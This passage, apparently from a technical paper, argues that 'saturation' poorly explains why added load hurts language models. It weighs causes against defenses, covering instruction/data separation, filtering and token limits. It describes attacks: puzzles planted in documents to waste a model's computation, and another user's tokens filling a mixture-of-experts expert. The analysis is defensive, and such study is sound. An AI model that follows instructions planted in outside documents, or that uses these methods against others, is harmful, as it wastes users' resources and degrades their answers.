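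"Saturating" is defensible as a loose warning, but exhaustion isn't the only explanation that predicts more harm from more load. Suppose a 50-token instruction competes with other text and all tokens receive equal attention. The instruction gets 5% of the attention weight in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.5% in a 10,000-token prompt, so adding text reduces its influence even though nothing has run out. Longer prompts can also be less like the model's training data, which would lead to the same prediction.

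The prediction is also unreliable unless "load" is defined more precisely. A puzzle that takes 7,000 tokens to solve may hardly affect the answer to another question, while a few misleading passages can make that answer considerably worse. Monotonous text can load a mixture-of-experts model more heavily than a difficult proof does.

The main problem is that different causes call for different defenses:

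| Cause | Should help | Should do little |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is too deep for one pass | More layers, or room for written reasoning | Separating instructions from data |
| Other content competes with an instruction | Filtering content, separating instructions from data | Limiting the length of the output |
| The input is unfamiliar | Training on more varied input, or rewriting it in an ordinary style | Limiting the length of the output |
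| Another user's tokens fill an expert | Removing the limit on places, or not mixing users in a batch | Filtering the victim's prompt |
| The model writes far too much | A limit on tokens per request | More layers |

Separating instructions from data means marking which text comes from the developer or user and which comes from outside sources such as web pages, and training the model to follow only the former. If this works, a planted puzzle can stay in the document without the model solving it. Filtering removes the puzzle, but may also remove information the user needs. Neither method gives the model more computation, so their success would be hard to explain if the real problem were a shortage of computation.

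Some defenses conflict with each other. A model that fails because a problem is too deep needs more tokens for reasoning, but a higher limit also lets an attacker waste more of them. A strict limit on output reduces that waste but can cut off legitimate requests, as it did when Qwen3-8B had only 512 tokens for reasoning and answering. A developer who knows only that the model was "saturated" can't tell whether to raise or lower the limit.

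Adding layers is the most natural response if a model seems to have run out of computation. It would help with problems that need more successive steps, but it wouldn't teach the model which instructions to follow. Doubling the number of layers at the same width would also roughly double the computation for every token, including the 7,000 that a planted puzzle adds.
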